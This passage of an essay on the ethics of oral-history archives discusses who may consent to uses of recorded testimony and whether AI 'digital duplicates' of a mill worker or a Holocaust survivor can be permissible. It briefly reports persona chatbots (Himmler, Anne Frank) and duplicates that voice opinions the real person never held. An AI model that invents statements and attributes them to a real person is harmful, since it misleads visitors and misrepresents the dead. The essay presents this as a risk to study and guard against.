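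CARE covers oral histories as well as songs and languages, so a group can have a say over a recording that one person made. The Spinoff quotes Shedlock, who calls individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (New Zealand European) idea. Shedlock argues that information about a family or tribe is collective by nature, because many people hold it at any one time. This is persuasive for a ceremonial song, since Joseph presumably sang what others had taught him and may not have had the authority to give it to Fewkes.

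The argument for giving community leaders the final say is weaker when the recording is a person's account of her own life. For example, a woman might record her life story, including criticism of her community's leaders, and tell the interviewer that everyone should hear it. If the archive had to close the tape at the leaders' request after her death, they could silence her criticism of them.

The narrator may also have refused a use that others now want. Suppose she was one of the last fluent speakers of her language and had said that nobody should copy her voice after she died. A language school now wants to clone it so that children can hear good pronunciation. The clone would help the children, but her refusal concerned her own voice, and the school could play the recordings she allowed or ask another speaker to make new ones.

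A community veto over testimony could suppress dissenting views. Eva Mozes Kor survived medical experiments on children at Auschwitz. In 1995 she went back and signed a statement forgiving all Nazis "in my own name". Other survivors found this controversial, and many still do. If survivors as a group had controlled each other's testimony, hers might never have reached the public. Canada's Supreme Court avoided this risk in the residential schools case by leaving the choice to each survivor.

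A fair division of authority would depend on what the speaker had the right to give away. The group should be able to refuse uses of anything the speaker held on its behalf, such as a ceremony, while the speaker should have the last word on her own story. If a recording contains both, a refusal from either should stop a voice or persona model, though it need not stop people from listening to the recording.

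The mill worker's archive could not simply apply the CARE principles to a factory town, because they rest on Indigenous peoples' right to govern themselves and on a long history of outsiders taking their knowledge. It would also be hard to say who speaks for a closed mill, since the union, the town council and the former managers could all claim to. The archive could usefully consult any of them about an exhibition, but none of them could consent on the mill worker's behalf.

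### Five conditions for a digital duplicate

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm approach the problem from the likeness itself. They use the term "digital duplicate" for a partial, at least semi-autonomous digital recreation of a real person, and they hold that creating and using one is permissible if:

- the person gives informed consent to its creation and continued use;
- it does at least some good;
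- the people who deal with it know what it is;
- its makers take suitable steps against harm and risk;
- nothing about the situation calls for the real person's presence.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh apply these conditions to an imagined duplicate of a Holocaust survivor. The duplicate would rephrase the survivor's testimony and answer questions the survivor never addressed, using a synthetic voice and generated video. Making such a duplicate from the 1984 tape would mean granting both Request B and Request C.

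Some people would say that only a witness can give testimony, so a duplicate can only simulate it. Kozlovski and Makhortykh accept that this argument has merit but think it is becoming theoretical, because nobody will be able to meet a survivor once the last ones have died. But visitors will still have the recordings, which contain a witness's own words, so a museum that builds a duplicate is choosing it over those recordings.

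Kozlovski and Makhortykh find consent a much harder problem. Living survivors are old and may not fully understand the technology, and they may be so eager to spread their stories that they give little thought to the risks. Even a well-informed survivor can't know what the program will say, so it is unclear whether anyone can give informed consent to it. It is also unclear who could withdraw consent after the survivor dies.

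They find it easy to show that a duplicate would do some good. Most interactive testimony comes from people who were children or teenagers during the war and lived long enough for museums to film them. Older survivors such as Primo Levi left rich written accounts, and generative software could present these in a more engaging form. But they consider "some good" too low a bar for genocide testimony and prefer to ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks, a standard that would also suit the mill worker's case.

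Museum visitors will usually realise that they are not talking to a living survivor, but they are less likely to know which replies come from the testimony and which the software composed. Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider this distinction especially important because collectors of testimony have long promised not to edit or alter what survivors say.

Most of the analysis concerns harm, with Kor as the main example. A duplicate that dwelt on her anger would misrepresent her, but so would one that talked only about forgiveness. If it invited people to hear her speak at the museum on Thursday, it would turn her into a puppet. If a visitor asked about the Rwandan genocide, it might extend her forgiveness to killers she had never discussed. Kor also recorded answers for Dimensions in Testimony, which plays a clip of her asking for another question when no recorded answer fits.

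Museums that run duplicates also take on responsibility for them. A chatbot posing as the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler told a user that it regretted terrible acts committed in its name, and one posing as Anne Frank responded to a question about blame by talking about the lessons of history. Kozlovski and Makhortykh point out that design choices and training data shape such replies. A curator may therefore have to answer for statements that nobody on the staff wrote or expected.

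They conclude that a survivor's duplicate could meet the conditions on presence, value and transparency, but that meeting those on consent and harm would take substantial work. They give no final verdict and want museums and educators to experiment with prototypes before the questions are settled, since people who know the history are better able than technology companies to notice what goes wrong.

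Danaher and Nyholm offer sufficient but not necessary conditions for a duplicate to be permissible, so a duplicate made without consent may still be permissible. The mill worker's lack of consent means only that the developer of Request C can't rely on their principle.

Anyone who thinks Request C is wrong needs a further premise, which the earlier argument about waiving norms provides. Crediting people with things they never said breaches a norm that only they can set aside. A developer who disagrees needs a reason to do without consent. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that consent may matter less as time passes, and note that requiring Julius Caesar's would be almost comic. But the mill worker died only fifteen years ago, and her daughter is alive. A person's likeness might reasonably be protected for 70 years after death, as copyright is in Britain.

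The five conditions are also not binding on anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* proposes backing them with enforceable legal rights. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Kozlovski and Nyholm join a larger group of researchers, including Hurshman and Voinea, who are working towards an international consensus.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that a duplicate could say "I" only when it quotes the testimony and introduce everything else with a disclaimer, or it could refer to the survivor in the third person throughout. This would help the mill worker's archive now. With the third-person version, a visitor who asked about the noise in the weaving room would read what the mill worker told her interviewer. One who asked about a later strike would learn that the mill worker never discussed it, and could then hear from a narrator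 who did.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh worry that using the third person would make the experience less immersive, which could be a real loss for a school group. But the program would no longer attribute opinions to her that she never expressed, as long as staff tested it for invented statements. The archive would then need permission only to use her recorded words, and the 1984 form arguably gives that permission. Her daughter could also try the exhibit before it opened.
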